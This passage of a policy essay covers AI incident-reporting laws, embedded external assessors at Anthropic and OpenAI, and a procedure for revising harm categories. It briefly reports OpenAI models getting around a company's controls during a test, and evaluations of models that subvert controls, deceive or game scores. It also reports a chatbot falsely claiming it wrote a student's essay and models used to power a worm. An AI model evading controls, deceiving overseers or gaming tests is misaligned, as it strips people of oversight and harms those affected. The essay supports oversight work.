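If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but California has to review only the developers' reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymized summary each year, which may show how many incidents occurred but not include enough detail for other developers to revise their lists.

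New York's law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the public will be able to report there too. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but a company may be able to delay the start of that period by investigating slowly. Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), written before the final amendments, says the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

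The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, to include those that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice also promise to track relevant information and take corrective action. In November 2025 the European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

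### Harms outside the definitions

The man who poisoned himself with bromide suffered serious harm to his health, so a similar case in the EU could count as a serious incident if investigators linked it to a covered model. It would not count in California, because one poisoning caused by a chatbot's bad advice fits none of the four definitions there. A thousand separate poisonings of this kind would not count either, because of the law's single-incident rule.

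The Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic found in 2025 would probably fall outside California's definition as well, since it caused no known deaths or billion-dollar losses. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify because OpenAI's models got around the company's controls during a test. A lawyer would have to decide whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to provoke that behaviour.

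Incident-reporting rules mostly exclude harm that comes through institutions. A school's false accusation of cheating causes no physical injury. In the EU it might still count if it involved a breach of rules against discrimination, for example because a detector flagged second-language writers more often. The AI Act also has a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, but if that covered a cheating detector, the duty would fall on the detector's maker, not the chatbot's developer. California's law explicitly excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not have treated the shutdown of Fable 5 as an incident, however much it harmed users.

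These limits are reasonable for warning governments about disasters, because officials who receive thousands of minor reports may overlook an important one. But a developer that collects only what the law requires will learn very little about the harms in its broad catalogue.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make a different objection to New York's law. The law selects models by the resources used to train them, but the danger from AI agents also depends on their autonomy, their tools and the setting in which people use them. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers can't monitor how people use a model that anyone can download, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to other companies that build and run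 products with such models.

They also want common standards for reports and easier ways to file them, because some companies have legal reasons to avoid reporting. One event they mention supports sharing reports quickly. After the Hugging Face break-in became known, developers found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. Other companies can use a detailed report of one incident to work out what to look for in their own records.

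### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, some outsiders have had much closer access to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

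Those redactions can be extensive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended significantly on redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge it themselves.

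The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and says that they will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Two of them have described their work in more detail:

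| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score) |
| Right or plan to publish | May explain the conditions and limits of its work | Plans to share findings with OpenAI and the public |

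These terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme seemed much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed that the programme fell short of the promise, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had set it up voluntarily.

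None of the published descriptions covers harm in society, such as a school's treatment of its pupils or a user's growing isolation. Transluce's review includes manipulation, but as model behavior in OpenAI's tests. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose head of policy, Irene Solaiman, did much of the work on evaluating social impacts. The discussions could widen the scope, but neither company has announced that they will.

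It would help if an assessor with access like an employee's also read a random sample of user complaints, especially those that staff had filed under "Other", and published the kinds of harm missing from the developer's list. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions would rarely apply, because a competitor could learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a count of complaints about schools.

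### A procedure for revising the list

Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring, review and reporting out of their survey of open problems to keep it manageable, so developers will find little help there with this stage. They could combine OpenAI's steps for handling incidents with ordinary checks on how people classify cases:

1. **Triage.** Staff establish what happened, deal with any continuing danger and check whether a legal deadline applies.
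2. **Match.** Two people separately assign the report to a category, with "none of these" as an option.
3. **Decide.** If the category's current test could have revealed the problem, the definition stays as it is. If a small change to the test would have been enough, the developer widens the definition. If the harm needs a different kind of test or a different team, it gets a new category.
4. **Assign.** A named person takes responsibility for each change, with a test and a date for review.
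5. **Publish.** The developer releases the old wording, the new wording and the reason. Staff then sort earlier reports again under the new definitions.

The rule in the third step is meant to stop the list from growing with every complaint. Changing definitions also makes it harder to compare one year's figures with the next, so staff should sort a sample of reports under both the old and new definitions.

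OpenAI already does part of the last step by promising to publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with reasons, within 30 days, as California requires of large developers. Neither the promise nor the California requirement applies to a broad catalogue. Only OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and senior managers may propose changes to the framework, so a support worker who spots a pattern in users' letters would first have to convince one of them.

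### One report, from letter to changelog

Suppose a mother writes to a chatbot's developer. Her son's teacher pasted his history essay into the chatbot and asked if it had written the essay. The chatbot said yes, and the school gave him a zero. He wrote the essay himself and has ten days to appeal.

An employee replies the same day with a statement for the school that the chatbot can't reliably identify text it generated. No legal deadline applies. Staff then paste in 100 essays from before chatbots existed, and the model labels 23 of them as its own. An analyst finds 2,600 conversations in the usage data in which people ask who wrote a text, and 180 in which people want help appealing against a cheating accusation.

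One coder files the letter under misinformation because the answer was false. The other chooses "none of these", which is correct under the definition because it mentions only harm to the person who reads the answer, and the boy never used the chatbot.

The misinformation test has no questions about authorship. Adding some would have revealed the false claims, so the developer widens the definition of misinformation to include harm to the people an answer is about. The wider definition doesn't cover the 180 appeals, many of which concern other companies' detectors. Testing the chatbot could not reveal the harm those detectors cause, so the developer adds a category for punishment based on a machine's judgement of who wrote something.

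The head of model behaviour takes on the first change. Her new test contains 500 texts, many by people writing in a second language. To pass, the model must decline to name the author of at least 495 of them. The head of education takes on the new category. He can't test a school, so he tracks the number of requests for help with appeals, interviews teachers at 20 schools and reports back in six months.

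The developer publishes both changes without identifying the boy or his school. When staff review last year's 400 reports under "Other", they find 31 that belong in the new category. The company had evidence of the problem months before the letter arrived, but nobody had grouped the reports.

### Signs that revision is failing

A growing "Other" category is the easiest warning sign to measure. If its share of reports rises from 4% to 12% in a year, people are probably using the product in ways the taxonomy doesn't describe. A shrinking share can also be a bad sign if coders agree less often over the same period, because they may be forcing strange cases into familiar categories.

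The source of each change is also informative. If a list changes only when the law does, as probably happened when OpenAI added manipulation back to its list in 2026, users' reports are having little effect. If every new category comes from one team, other teams may have no way to propose one. A developer that repeatedly learns of its worst harms from journalists or lawsuits should check whether its staff had received earlier reports and where they filed them.

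Delays also matter. OpenAI, for example, was slow to add emotional reliance to its standard tests. A developer could publish the typical time between the first report of a harm and the first test for it, and how many categories still have no test. If a developer keeps revising its definitions without changing its tests, it improves the taxonomy document without improving the product.
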